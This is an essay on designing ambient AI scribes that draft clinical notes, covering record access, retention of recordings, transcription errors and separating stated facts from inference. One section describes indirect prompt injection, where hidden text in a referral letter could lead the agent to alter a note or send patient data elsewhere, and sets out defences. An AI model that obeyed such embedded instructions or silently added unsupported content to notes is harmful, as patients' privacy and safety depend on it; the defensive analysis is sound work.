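An agent without access to the record has to guess details that the clinic already has on file. In Fox and colleagues' census, for example, products made up names and sexes. A few fields from the appointment system would supply the patient's name, age and sex and the type of visit.

Giving the agent more access to the patient's record can make the note worse. If the record contains a ten-year-old entry of "no known drug allergies", the agent may use it in place of the inaudible answer about allergies in the invented call, and the clinician would have no sign that the question is still open. The agent might also copy a 5 mg dose of amlodipine from the record, but a hospital could have changed the dose last month, and the instruction to stop the drug is complete without it.

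An error can also become more convincing each time a note repeats it. Once the clinician signs the new note, the old allergy entry has a recent date and a signature. If the next draft repeats it, a later reader may see three notes that agree, although they all come from one entry. Khozam, a chief pharmacy information officer in the NHS, warns in *We can fix the hidden flaws in ambient voice technology* that other clinicians and systems will build on a wrong note once someone has saved it as fact. The article doesn't measure how often this happens. People already cause the same problem by copying and pasting old notes, but an agent could repeat old entries in every visit without anyone deciding to.

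Khozam recommends tagging every AI output with what generated it, when, and from which sources. If someone discovers an error, the clinic can then use the tags to find the other notes it affected. The tags would also let the clinic stop the agent from using its own earlier drafts as evidence.

Khozam also warns that suppliers may give a tool the access of a general "clinician" role, which can be wider than that of the person using it. A summary could then show a clinician information that they aren't allowed to see. The agent should read something only if it passes three tests:

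Readable = this patient's record ∩ what this clinician may see ∩ what the clinic has approved for this type of note

The symbol ∩ means that an item must be in all three groups. For a routine telephone consultation, the approved sources might look like this:

| Source | Setting |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, sex and type of visit | Read automatically |
| Current medicines and allergies, with their dates | Read only to check the draft, never to fill a gap |
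| Test results | Read when the clinician selects them |
| Earlier notes, letters and patient messages | Read when the clinician selects them |
| Earlier transcripts | Blocked |
| Other patients' records | Blocked |

A discharge summary needs far more of the record than a note of a spoken encounter does, so the clinic should approve sources separately for each type of document. The main drawback of a short list of sources is that the agent may miss something important in an old letter. A clinician who relies on the agent to find such things needs a tool designed and tested for searching records, rather than a drafting agent that reads everything.

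### Letters and messages are data, never instructions

An LLM receives its instructions, the transcript and any documents as text, and it doesn't reliably separate text it should follow from text it should only use as information. Khozam quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". The model may therefore follow a sentence in a referral letter that reads like an instruction, a problem security specialists call indirect prompt injection.

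The clinician who opens the letter may be unable to see the instruction. Someone could have hidden it deliberately, but Khozam points out that messy formatting can have a similar effect by accident. The note could contain a small error that nobody notices, or the agent could send patient data to the wrong place.

Developers can mark where each document begins and ends and tell the model to treat documents as data, but the clinic also needs protections that don't depend on the model. Software can remove hidden text before the LLM receives a letter, or extract only the fields required for the note, such as the date and the test result. An agent without permission to send messages can't send patient data to a stranger, even if a letter contains instructions to do so. The draft should also list the documents that the agent used, so that a clinician who finds a strange sentence knows which documents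 to check.

Khozam argues that connecting record systems would reduce the risk, because clinicians would no longer copy letters in by hand. Connections would reduce copying errors and make sources easier to trace. But a letter that arrives through an approved connection can contain the same hidden text, so the agent still has to treat it as data.

The agent should treat what people say during the consultation as material for the note, not as instructions. If the patient says, "Put down that I need stronger painkillers," the note can record the request, but the agent must not add painkillers to the plan. Some products also accept spoken commands, but it is safer for the clinician to use a button or a separate text box, because then nothing said during the consultation can change how the agent works.

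### When to delete the recording

A recording of a consultation contains far more private information than the note, such as small talk, a husband's medicines and anything the patient regretted saying. Deleting it early leaves less to leak or misuse. But the recording is also the best evidence of what people said, and without it, anyone resolving a dispute has to weigh the patient's memory against the clinician's note.

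Practice varies:

| Source | What happens to the audio |
|---|---|
| NHS England's guidance | The organisation can delete the audio and transcript after the clinician signs off the summary, or keep them longer to monitor safety and accuracy |
| Sharp, according to the lawsuit | The file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month |
| Dayton Children's, according to the lawsuit | The vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from visits to improve its models |

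If the audio is deleted at sign-off, a clinician who signs without reading the draft also deletes the evidence that would reveal its errors. Suppose the draft from the example call wrongly said "no known drug allergies" and the clinician signed it that evening. A week later, the patient reads the note and says they had reported a penicillin allergy. If the clinic still had the audio, it could establish that the answer was inaudible and that the agent had made up the entry. It could then check whether other notes had the same problem.

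Keeping only the transcript is a weaker compromise. A transcript takes less storage and contains no voices, but it may include the speech recogniser's mistakes, and the clinic would have no recording to check it against.

Patients' rights to the recording also differ. In the UK, they can ask for a copy of any audio or transcript that the organisation still holds, and NHS England says the organisation must pause deletion once it receives the request. In the United States, a Washington judge ruled in 2026 that a patient had no right to the recording of a visit. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that the judge considered the audio administrative and compared it to handwritten notes. The ruling is one of the first of its kind in the US, and other courts may disagree. A clinic that can refuse to share the audio should at least check it when a patient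 disputes the note.

A reasonable policy is to keep the audio and transcript for a short fixed period after the visit, long enough for the patient to read the note, and then delete them automatically from both the clinic's and the supplier's systems. Thirty days is a sensible starting point, though the exact number is a judgement. The countdown should start at the visit, not when the note is signed, so that an unsigned draft doesn't delay deletion indefinitely. A complaint, an access request or a suspected safety incident should stop the countdown for that recording. During the 30 days, only people checking a note should be able to open the audio, and the software should log each time they do.

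This policy leaves more private material exposed than deleting the audio at sign-off would. A clinic that handles particularly sensitive conversations could reasonably choose a shorter period, or not record them at all. Whichever period it chooses, it should keep the consent log and the list of sources for as long as it keeps the note. They contain much less private information than the audio, and they show who agreed to the recording and what the agent read.

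## Make a transcript that shows what was not heard

Automatic checks usually compare the draft with the transcript, so they can't catch an error that is already in the transcript. If the speech recogniser turns "ramipril 2.5 milligrams" into "ramipril 25 milligrams", the draft will list ten times the right dose and still match the transcript. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of "upper right canine" becoming "upper left canine". Errors like this are hard to spot because the sentence still makes sense, and clinicians may trust a transcript more once software has tidied its grammar.

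### Ten lost fillers and one wrong dose

Word error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of words spoken, gives every word the same weight. In the invented call, the clinician's instruction about medicines ("Right. Stop the amlodipine, start indapamide, no, sorry, ramipril 2.5 milligrams once a day") has 14 words. Suppose the clinician had also said "um" ten times, for a total of 24:

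| Error in the transcript | Word error rate | Effect on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| All ten "um"s missing | 10/24 = 42% | None |
| "25" instead of "2.5" | 1/24 = 4% | Ten times the dose |
| "now" instead of "no" | 1/24 = 4% | "Start indapamide now", so the patient may get both drugs |

The harmless transcript has ten times the error rate of the dangerous ones. Error rates can mislead on a larger scale too. In the 57 mock consultations that Behling used, medical terms made up only 2.7% of the words, so a recogniser could get them all wrong and add less than three points to its error rate. Behling's separate score for medical terms helps with drug names because it treats each name as a unit, so "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" counts as a complete miss. But it doesn't count bare numbers, so it wouldn't catch the wrong dose of ramipril.

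In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rated 298 errors in transcripts of patients' speech by how much each would change their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked these ratings poorly, and measures designed to compare meaning did only somewhat better. An LLM judge matched the clinicians' agreed rating in 90% of 50 test cases. It requires a correct transcript for comparison, so a clinic can use it to test a speech recogniser but not to check a live consultation.

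### What a little background noise does

*Beyond WER*, a June 2026 preprint, examines how transcription errors affect an LLM's output. The researchers added different kinds of noise to the same dialogues and kept the LLM's settings unchanged. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate only from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of unsafe outputs doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. The few extra errors included lost negatives and wrong numbers. With much louder steady noise, 40.4% of outputs were unsafe.

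On average, an extra transcription error did the most damage in mild noise, because many of the errors caused by louder noise were harmless. These percentages come from one combination of models and from noise that the researchers added, so they don't predict how often a commercial product will fail. They do show that a clinic can't assume a fan is harmless just because it barely changes the word error rate. A quiet room doesn't guarantee safe output either, since more than one output in eight was unsafe without added noise.

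Noise also seems to affect names more than other words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a separate study of everyday dictation, found that every system it tested got names right less often than other words. Much of the gap came from messages that people whispered or recorded with a fan on, and no system had a clear gap in quiet English recordings. The names were of people, products and apps, so the result may not hold for drug names. Still, moving the microphone closer to the patient and turning off the fan are easy precautions.

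### Whose speech gets the worse transcript

Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, tested eight recognisers on 162 real interviews at an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital. The word error rates for three of them show how much the language matters:

| Recogniser | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34% | 39% | 54% |
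| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 72% | 99% |

Newer models may well do better, but a supplier's figure for English is a poor guide to performance in Kannada. Error rates were also higher for patients than for clinicians. With Sarvam's recogniser, the median was 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for doctors. Kumar and colleagues suggest that microphone placement, overlapping speech and local vocabulary contribute to the gap. The gap matters because the patient is usually the only source for symptoms and allergies.

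The evidence on accents is mixed. Fatapour and colleagues found that Whisper and a related system, WhisperX, made significantly more errors with non-native English speakers, although correction by an LLM recovered the lost accuracy. In the simulations for *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, the patient's accent made no significant difference to the number of errors. The two results may not conflict, because the second study counted errors in the finished summaries rather than in individual words, and an LLM can often work out a garbled word from its context.

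In the same simulations, recognition varied much more across speech impairments. It was nearly perfect for cleft palate and vowel disorders but much worse for phonological impairment, in which a person regularly drops sounds or replaces them with others. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue that scribes' errors disproportionately affect people with speech disorders or psychiatric illness, and call for audits. A clinic should therefore ask for results by language, accent and impairment, because a good average can hide a group of patients for whom the product barely works.

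Interpreters are another source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that AI scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes in simulated English and Spanish encounters. Even a perfect English transcript wouldn't reveal these mistakes, so someone has to check the original speech.

### The right words from the wrong person

*From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) reports that the better of two open-source speaker-labelling systems had a 21.1% error rate on real conversations between clinicians and patients. Missed speech accounted for 9.0 percentage points, speech assigned to the wrong person for 7.9, and sounds wrongly labelled as speech for 4.2. Adding transcription and an LLM-based tool meant to tidy the labels raised the error rate to 41.5%, partly because the tool merged neighbouring stretches of speech.

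Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts with such mistakes. One gave the patient a spouse's transplant history, and another included chemotherapy orders for a different patient, which a nurse had come in to discuss. A draft of the invented call might similarly list the husband's warfarin as the patient's. A clinician's question can also be recorded as the patient's statement, according to *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. The software needs an "unknown speaker" label so that it doesn't have to attribute every remark to one of the expected speakers.

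Short answers are especially likely to be transcribed wrongly. In recordings of home nursing visits, *Decoding disparities* (2024) found a word error rate of 86% for utterances of under five words and 37% for those of more than eleven, mainly because the software assigned correct words to the wrong speaker. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a second model that checks one-word answers, which recognisers can confuse with similar words ("five" and "fine", for example). The developers report that it cut errors in these answers from 2.4% to 0.2% and added only a tenth of a second of delay.

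This second model picks whichever word fits the conversation best. That is reasonable for "okay" but risky for allergies. Many patients answer "no" to the allergy question, so a model that favours the expected answer could write "no" for a patient who didn't say it.

### Text invented during silence

Recognisers can also produce words when nobody is speaking. In a 2024 study, Whisper transcribed more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said, and these were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

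The problem persists in Whisper large-v3, which many people still use. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gave the model 42 clips of room noise without speech, and it produced words for 61.9% of them. That rate is about sixty times the older one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the older clips contained speech. Zolkepli also tested the model without the filters that a commercial product might add.

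Training a speech recogniser to output nothing during silence can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper trained this way produced words for 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the spoken test phrases, compared with 69.8% for standard large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by training on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases.

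Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reduced invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, without retraining it. The remaining errors are still far too common to rely on a recogniser alone to tell whether a patient answered.

### Mark the gap and keep it open

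The transcript should distinguish between silence and speech that the recogniser couldn't make out:

| Sound | What the transcript contains | What the drafting model may do |
|---|---|---|
| A clear word | The word | Use it |
| A doubtful word | The word, a confidence score and any alternatives | Use it, with a flag if it affects care |
| Unintelligible speech | "Inaudible", with the time and the speaker if known | Leave the matter open |
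| No speech | "No speech", with the time | Add nothing |

The confidence score estimates how likely it is that the recogniser got the word right. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a recogniser for lectures and interviews, compares three ways to get one: using the recogniser's own probabilities, checking whether a second recogniser agrees, and stretching the audio slightly to see whether the result changes. None of these proves that a word is right, because a wrong word can still score high. A separate speech detector should therefore check for invented text. If it finds no speech where the recogniser produced words, the software should mark the conflict rather than silently delete the words, because the detector may have missed a quiet answer.

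Confidence scores also make it safer for an LLM to correct the transcript. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) found that an LLM without these scores changed correct words to make sentences more grammatical. When given the scores, it made harmful changes to 1.1% to 5.0% of high-confidence utterances, depending on the dataset. For clinical notes, the software should keep the original wording next to any correction.

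If the software flagged every doubtful word, the clinician would spend too long checking them. If 2% of the words in a 1,500-word consultation were doubtful, there would be 30 to check, which would take five minutes at ten seconds each. The software should flag only those that affect something the clinician must verify before signing, such as a dose, or that leave it unclear who was speaking.

Ordinary code, rather than an instruction, should stop the drafting model from filling in an "inaudible" mark. *Beyond WER* tested a similar rule, which leaves safety-critical fields empty unless the model can supply a word-for-word quotation from the transcript. In the loud, steady noise, the rule reduced unsafe outputs from 40.4% to 33.5%. The gain is modest, probably in part because the transcript itself can be wrong, so a misheard dose such as "ramipril 25 milligrams" would pass.

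For the allergy field, the code should accept only words from the patient or someone answering for them. Otherwise the model could quote the clinician's question, "Are you allergic to any medicines?", as evidence. In the invented call, nobody answers audibly, so the field stays open. The rule would also block entries like the aspirin allergy in Fox and colleagues' census.

### Ask again while the patient is there

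An open field accurately shows that an answer was not heard, but the clinician still needs the answer. The software should process speech during the call and show a short prompt, such as "Allergy answer not heard", when the clinician pauses or tries to end the recording. The clinician can then say, "Sorry, I didn't catch that. Are you allergic to any medicines?" Asking again takes a few seconds. Calling the patient back that evening takes much longer, and by then the clinician may already have prescribed something.

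"Inaudible" describes the recording, so the clinician may still have heard the answer. If so, they can repeat it aloud for the patient to confirm ("So, penicillin gives you a rash?") or type it in. If the call drops before anyone can ask again, the note should read "Allergies: asked, answer not heard" and the software should create a reminder to follow up.

The clinician should confirm medicines and doses aloud even when the transcript looks clear. If the clinician reads the plan and doses back, the software has a second version to compare with the first, and the patient can object to a mistake. If the two versions differ, the software should ask the clinician which is right. A speech recogniser may get an unfamiliar drug name wrong the same way both times, so the clinician should select unusual medicines from a list.

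Sometimes the clinician should stop using the agent. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* recommends clear criteria for switching it off when a patient's speech creates a high risk of errors. A clinic could also require manual notes if it hasn't tested the product in the patient's language, or if important answers remain inaudible after the clinician has asked again. The software should show during the visit whether it is receiving usable speech, because a clinician who discovers an empty transcript afterwards has to write the note from memory.

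### Notes written directly from audio

Some models skip the transcript and write the note directly from the recording. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a research competition, the Beyond Transcription Challenge, that requires entrants to do this for SOAP notes. This avoids carrying a speech recogniser's mistakes into the note. Ugan, Retkowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Speech-to-SOAP* that it can also preserve coughs and other sounds that a transcript may lose.

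The competition's small models are not ready for clinics. Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026) report in *JYVA at BeTraC* that their own model scored 0.501 and the best scored 0.543, where 1 means the notes contain exactly the same medical concepts as the reference notes. Their model performed well on poor audio, scoring 0.48 on nine dialogues with degraded speech, compared with 0.31 for a simpler model trained on the same task.

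Earlier in their work, restricting how the original model generated text raised the share of properly structured notes from 47% to 98.5%, but it also raised the rate of unsupported numbers from 15% to 60%. The notes looked much better but were less reliable. Further training and a new design cut the rate of unsupported numbers to 7.5%.

Dkhissi and colleagues found these errors by comparing the notes with the source dialogues and reference notes, but a clinic that relied only on a direct model would have neither. If the model's draft of the invented call read "no known drug allergies", the clinician would see no "inaudible" mark and would have to replay the audio to check, assuming the clinic had kept it. The model also has no separate step for identifying speakers, which makes it harder to check whose warfarin the draft refers to.

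A clinic could run an ordinary recogniser alongside the direct model and use its transcript only for checking. The two systems would probably make somewhat different mistakes, so disagreements between them could reveal errors. But the recogniser's mistakes would cause false alarms, and the clinic would have to pay for both systems. A direct model would be easier to trust if it linked each statement to the few seconds of audio that support it, so the clinician could listen to, for example, the patient's answer about allergies without replaying the whole call.

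## Keep stated facts apart from inference in the draft

Even with a perfect transcript, the drafting model still has to decide how to word the note. In the invented call the patient says, "My ankles are puffy", and a note could record that in several ways:

| Wording in the note | What it adds to the patient's words |
|---|---|
| Puffy ankles | Nothing |
| Ankle swelling | Nothing that matters |
| Ankle oedema | Fluid is causing the swelling |
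| Pitting oedema of both ankles | Someone pressed the skin and it left a dent |
| Amlodipine-induced oedema | A cause |

The last phrase is a diagnosis, even though each phrase looks like a small rewording of the one above it. Quoting everyone word for word would avoid the problem, but it would produce a second transcript, which busy clinicians are unlikely to read. The drafting model has to paraphrase, so a clinic needs a rule for where paraphrase stops and inference begins.

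### Five tiers of support

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) sort the claims in a note by how far each goes beyond the conversation. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells this kind of documentation software.

| Tier | Example | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase, or another name for the same drug | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain"; Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
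| 3. Inference | Burning pain in the upper abdomen and antacid use become "likely peptic ulcer disease" | Supported |
| 4. Overreach | A family history of bowel cancer that nobody mentioned | Unsupported |
| 5. Contradiction | The patient denies drinking alcohol, but the note calls a problem alcohol-related | Unsupported |

Almost everyone would accept the verdicts on the first two tiers and the last two. The dispute is about the third.

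Vachhani and colleagues at Augnito generated SOAP notes from 100 transcripts and had an LLM judge check the claims. Under literal instructions to flag anything that nobody had directly stated, the judge flagged an average of 35.2% of claims. The average fell to 9.1% when it was instructed to accept paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The researchers conclude that most of what a literal judge flags is sound clinical writing.

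The experiment's support for that conclusion is weaker than the numbers make it look. Under the permissive instructions, the judge also had a medical reference to consult and could look for evidence in every section of the note, so the wording of the instructions may not explain the whole drop. The two averages could also match even if the judge and the annotators flagged different claims. A clinician who accepts "peptic ulcer disease" as a reasonable inference is judging whether it makes medical sense, not whether the doctor in the room had reached that diagnosis, which only that doctor can confirm.

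### What a literal rule gets wrong

The literal judge wrongly flagged some synonyms. It flagged "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had called it Zestril, one of its brand names.

Mistakes like these would quickly use up a clinician's checking time. At a 35% rate, a note with 30 claims would have ten or eleven flags. Checking them at ten seconds each would take more than a minute and a half, about twice the average time saved per note in the JAMA study. Vachhani and colleagues also warn that training a model to satisfy a literal judge may produce notes that match the transcript but are clinically incomplete.

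### What a permissive rule lets through

The paper includes one of its transcripts with the resulting note. A man has had burning pain in his upper abdomen for three weeks, mostly after meals, and has taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach and orders tests, including one for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. When the patient asks whether it is serious, the doctor says they need to do some tests.

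The note's Assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease", without a qualifier such as "likely". The permissive judge accepted this. It is a good guess, and the doctor may well have thought the same, but a later reader would take it for the doctor's conclusion.

The judge also accepted a suggestion to consider a specialist referral if the symptoms persisted, which the doctor never mentioned, because guidelines support it. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains no vital signs.

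Smaller changes in the same note are easier to miss:

| In the conversation | In the note | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The pain "sometimes wakes me up" | "Frequently awakening him from sleep" | The symptom sounds worse |
| He smoked "for about fifteen years" | "15 pack-year history" | He now smoked 20 cigarettes a day |
| He took ibuprofen with food "sometimes, but not always" | "Often without food" | The risk sounds higher |
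| Nobody mentions his age | "54-year-old" | The note gained an age |
| Follow up "in four weeks" | "Reassess in 4-8 weeks and follow up in 4 weeks" | The plan has two intervals |

The smoking entry could matter years later because doctors use total pack-years to help decide who should have lung cancer screening. A pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for one year, and this patient may have smoked five a day or forty.

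*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from Abridge, another scribe company, sorts inferences into "reasonable" and "questionable." An inference is reasonable if other interpretations are highly unlikely and most clinicians would feel confident making it from the transcript alone. It is questionable if other interpretations are also plausible. This test is stricter than Augnito's, but Abridge's own example shows how hard it is to apply. The patient is continuing metformin and having their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, monitored. The note mentions diabetes, which Abridge counts as a reasonable inference. But doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and monitor it with the same test, so the note could record a disease the patient doesn't have.

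Clinicians may not agree on such cases either. Fox and colleagues cite research by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Why "likely" is not enough

The agent could hedge an inference, as in "likely peptic ulcer disease", to tell the reader that nobody has confirmed it. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when another LLM later reads such a hedge. They took hospital records from 300 admissions and had one model add a diagnosis that wasn't in the record, worded as an unresolved possibility. A second model then summarised the hospital stay from the altered record and, for comparison, from an otherwise identical version without the added diagnosis.

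The edit alone caused the added diagnosis to appear in 24.6% of the summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unrelated. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The summaries nearly always kept the hedge, but they also kept the diagnosis, and their usual quality scores did not detectably change.

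A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the additions were actually unsupported. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. These are small numbers from artificially edited records, so they don't show how often this happens in practice, but they suggest that a hedged guess from one visit can reappear in a later summary.

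### Paraphrase in the note, inference in a question

A workable rule is to include only what people said in the body of the note, quoted or faithfully paraphrased, and to leave out anything the agent inferred. If the missing information matters, the software shows the clinician a labelled question next to the draft.

The instructions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* include a good test for paraphrases. A paraphrase fails if a clinician who read the note would understand the patient in a meaningfully different way from what the transcript supports. "Emesis" for "vomiting" and "lisinopril" for "Zestril" pass. "Frequently" for "sometimes" fails, as does "15 pack-year" when the transcript doesn't support that figure. Applying the test still takes judgement, but far less than deciding which diagnoses are reasonable.

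How much a question may suggest depends on its subject. The clinician in the invented call never says how the patient should take the ramipril, so "By mouth?" is harmless to ask. If a diagnosis is missing, the agent should only name the gap, as in "No assessment recorded", because the MHRA treats software that suggests diagnoses as a medical device. In Australia, the TGA exempts scribes that add no clinical content "not explicitly stated by the health professional".

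The next reader of a note needs a working diagnosis, and Vachhani and colleagues would object that a note without one is incomplete. The clinician can supply it in a few seconds by telling the patient the suspected diagnosis while the agent is still recording. This also lets the patient hear it.

### Six fields for every statement

Software cannot check whether a model has followed an instruction to "keep facts and inferences separate." It is better to have the model produce a list of statements, each with the same six fields, and have ordinary code assemble the note from that list.

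| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Text | The wording for the note |
| Source label | Patient, clinician, medical record, inference or unknown |
| Lines | The transcript lines that support the statement |
| Speaker | The person who said it |
| Certainty | Definite, hedged or unclear |
| Status | Reported, observed, planned, done, retracted or unknown |

The source label and the speaker can differ. If a husband describes the patient's medicines, the label is "patient" because he is speaking on the patient's behalf, but the speaker field names him. A clinic may want a seventh field for the person the statement is about, since people who speak for the patient also talk about themselves.

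The new prescription in the invented call would look like this:

```
{
  "text": "Start ramipril 2.5 mg once a day",
  "source": "clinician",
  "lines": [8],
  "speaker": "clinician",
  "certainty": "definite",
  "status": "planned"
}
```

The code then leaves out any statement with the source label "inference" or the status "retracted". It can also reject a statement that has no supporting lines, unless the source is the medical record or the statement marks a gap.

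Researchers have already used similar formats. *AegisVox* (2026) prints instructions for a drafting model that starts from a fixed list of facts. For every item in the note, the model must cite at least one fact from the list and copy the supporting quotation exactly, including the punctuation. It must not infer missing diagnoses, examinations, tests or treatments. A clinic should still test such a format before relying on it, because in one of Asgari and colleagues' experiments, having an older model list the facts first made the notes much worse.

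The labels can be wrong. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to answer general questions from documents and to tag each sentence with its source sentence and with "quotation", "compression" or "inference". On a scale where 100 means every tag was right and none was missing, GPT-5 scored 17.9 and the best of the 14 existing models scored 44.6. A model the researchers trained for the task reached 51.2. The scoring was strict, since both the source sentence and the type had to match, and none of the material was medical. But the models did best on quotations and much worse on inferences, so a clinic can't simply trust the "inference" label. The software has to check labels against the transcript.

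Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) found that turning on GPT-5.4's reasoning mode lowered the quality of its SOAP notes on all three sets of consultations in the study.

Some of this information can accompany the note after the clinician signs it. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide to a common format for exchanging health records, describes a tag that marks a whole document or a single entry as produced or altered by AI. The tag alone can't separate fact from inference, because every line of an AI draft would qualify for it. A linked record can add which model produced the entry, what information the model used and who verified the entry, so a clinic could store the supporting lines there.

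### Denials, dates and normal findings

The agent should write "denies chest pain" only if the patient said they had none, whether or not they were asked. The note should not include symptoms that nobody raised.

One answer can cover several symptoms. In the Augnito transcript, the doctor asks about blood in the stool, blood in the vomit and black stools together. The patient answers, "No, nothing like that", and the note correctly lists three denials. But the first word of an answer can mislead. When the doctor asks about weight loss, the same patient reports some by replying, "Not intentionally. Maybe a couple pounds".

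When information is unknown, the agent should record why. "Not asked", "asked, answer not heard" and "patient unsure" call for different follow-up, and a blank field doesn't show which one applies.

The agent should record dates in the patient's words and add a calendar date only when those words identify a single day. If the patient says "yesterday", the agent can add the date in brackets after the word. It should leave "since last week" as spoken, and a later reader can work out the possible range from the visit date on the note.

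Normal examination findings should appear only when the clinician states or enters them. This rule means the draft will miss some findings, because clinicians see a great deal that they never mention. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* compared 862 claims in rehabilitation therapists' own notes with transcripts of the sessions. A majority of five LLM judges found no support in the transcript for 475 of them. Much of what a therapist records, such as how well a patient walks, comes from watching the patient.

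An agent that follows the rule will therefore leave gaps in its notes, probably more for a physiotherapy session than for a telephone call. Clinicians can fill them by describing findings aloud during the examination or typing them in afterwards, and the findings have the status "observed" either way. A button that inserts a block of normal findings would be faster but would bring back the template problem that Weiner and colleagues suspected in notes written without AI.

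### Retractions, plans and questions

When someone corrects themselves, the note should contain the final version. The agent can't identify that version line by line, because the correction may come later in the conversation. In an example from Abridge, a patient thinks they take Prozac, the clinician replies "Okay, got it", and the patient then remembers that it is Lexapro.

The software should keep the withdrawn version in its data, marked "retracted", so that the clinician can check what the correction replaced. A correction doesn't always make clear how much it cancels. In line 8 of the invented call, "no, sorry" most naturally applies only to indapamide, but a model could read it as also cancelling "stop the amlodipine", which would leave the patient taking both amlodipine and ramipril. The software should therefore flag corrections that affect treatment, even when the draft looks right.

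Some rejected options belong in the note because they help explain the treatment chosen. If a clinician says, "I'd normally give you amoxicillin, but you're allergic to penicillin, so we'll use doxycycline," the agent should record that the clinician chose doxycycline because of the penicillin allergy and make clear that the clinician did not prescribe amoxicillin.

The draft records a test or treatment as "planned" until someone says it has happened, and lists two drugs as options until the clinician picks one. It does not record a question as a plan or a completed action. In one consultation from Fox and colleagues' census, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, but Scribe C's note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit.

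### When the record and the patient disagree

Suppose the patient says they have no allergies, but their record lists a penicillin allergy from 2016. The patient may have forgotten it, or a specialist may have ruled it out since. The agent can't know which, so it shouldn't choose between the two accounts. The draft should say that the patient reported no allergies, with a flag beside the statement showing the older entry and its date. The clinician then asks the patient about it. Until someone resolves the conflict, the allergy must stay on the allergy list, because wrongly removing it could be far more dangerous than leaving it for another week.

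The record and the patient can disagree and both be right. The record may list one tablet a day because that is what a doctor prescribed, while the patient takes half a tablet because a whole one makes them dizzy. The note needs both facts. If the model changes the patient's dose to match the record, the note loses the more useful fact, which is how much the patient actually takes.

Clinicians also read aloud from the record. In the Augnito transcript, the doctor says, "We have hypertension in your chart", and the patient confirms it. The agent should label the source "medical record", list the doctor as the speaker, and cite both lines as support. Later readers can then see that the diagnosis came from an earlier entry rather than this visit.

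### The invented call, line by line

Line 1 is only a greeting, so it produces no statement. Nobody hedges in this call, so the table leaves out the certainty field.

| Line | Statement | Source label | Speaker | Status | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Puffy ankles "since last week" | Patient | Patient | Reported | Subjective |
| 3–4 | Home blood pressure 152/94 | Patient | Patient | Reported | Subjective |
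| 5–6 | Allergies: asked, answer not heard | Unknown | Patient | Unknown | Subjective, with a flag |
| 7 | Husband takes warfarin | None, as it isn't about the patient | Husband | Reported | Left out |
| 8 | Stop amlodipine | Clinician | Clinician | Planned | Plan |
| 8 | Start indapamide | Clinician | Clinician | Retracted | Left out, but visible in the flag on ramipril |
| 8 | Start ramipril 2.5 mg once a day | Clinician | Clinician | Planned | Plan, with a flag |
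| 9 | Kidney blood test in two weeks | Clinician | Clinician | Planned | Plan |
| None | Telephone call | Medical record | Nobody | Done | Objective |
| None | No assessment stated | Unknown | Nobody | Unknown | Assessment, with a flag |
| 2 and 8 | Amlodipine caused the swelling | Inference | Nobody | Unknown | Left out |

The clinician doesn't need to see most of these labels. The draft on the screen would be short:

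> **Subjective:** Puffy ankles "since last week". Home blood pressure 152/94, read out by patient. Allergies: asked, answer not heard.
> **Objective:** Telephone call. No examination findings stated.
> **Assessment:** None stated.
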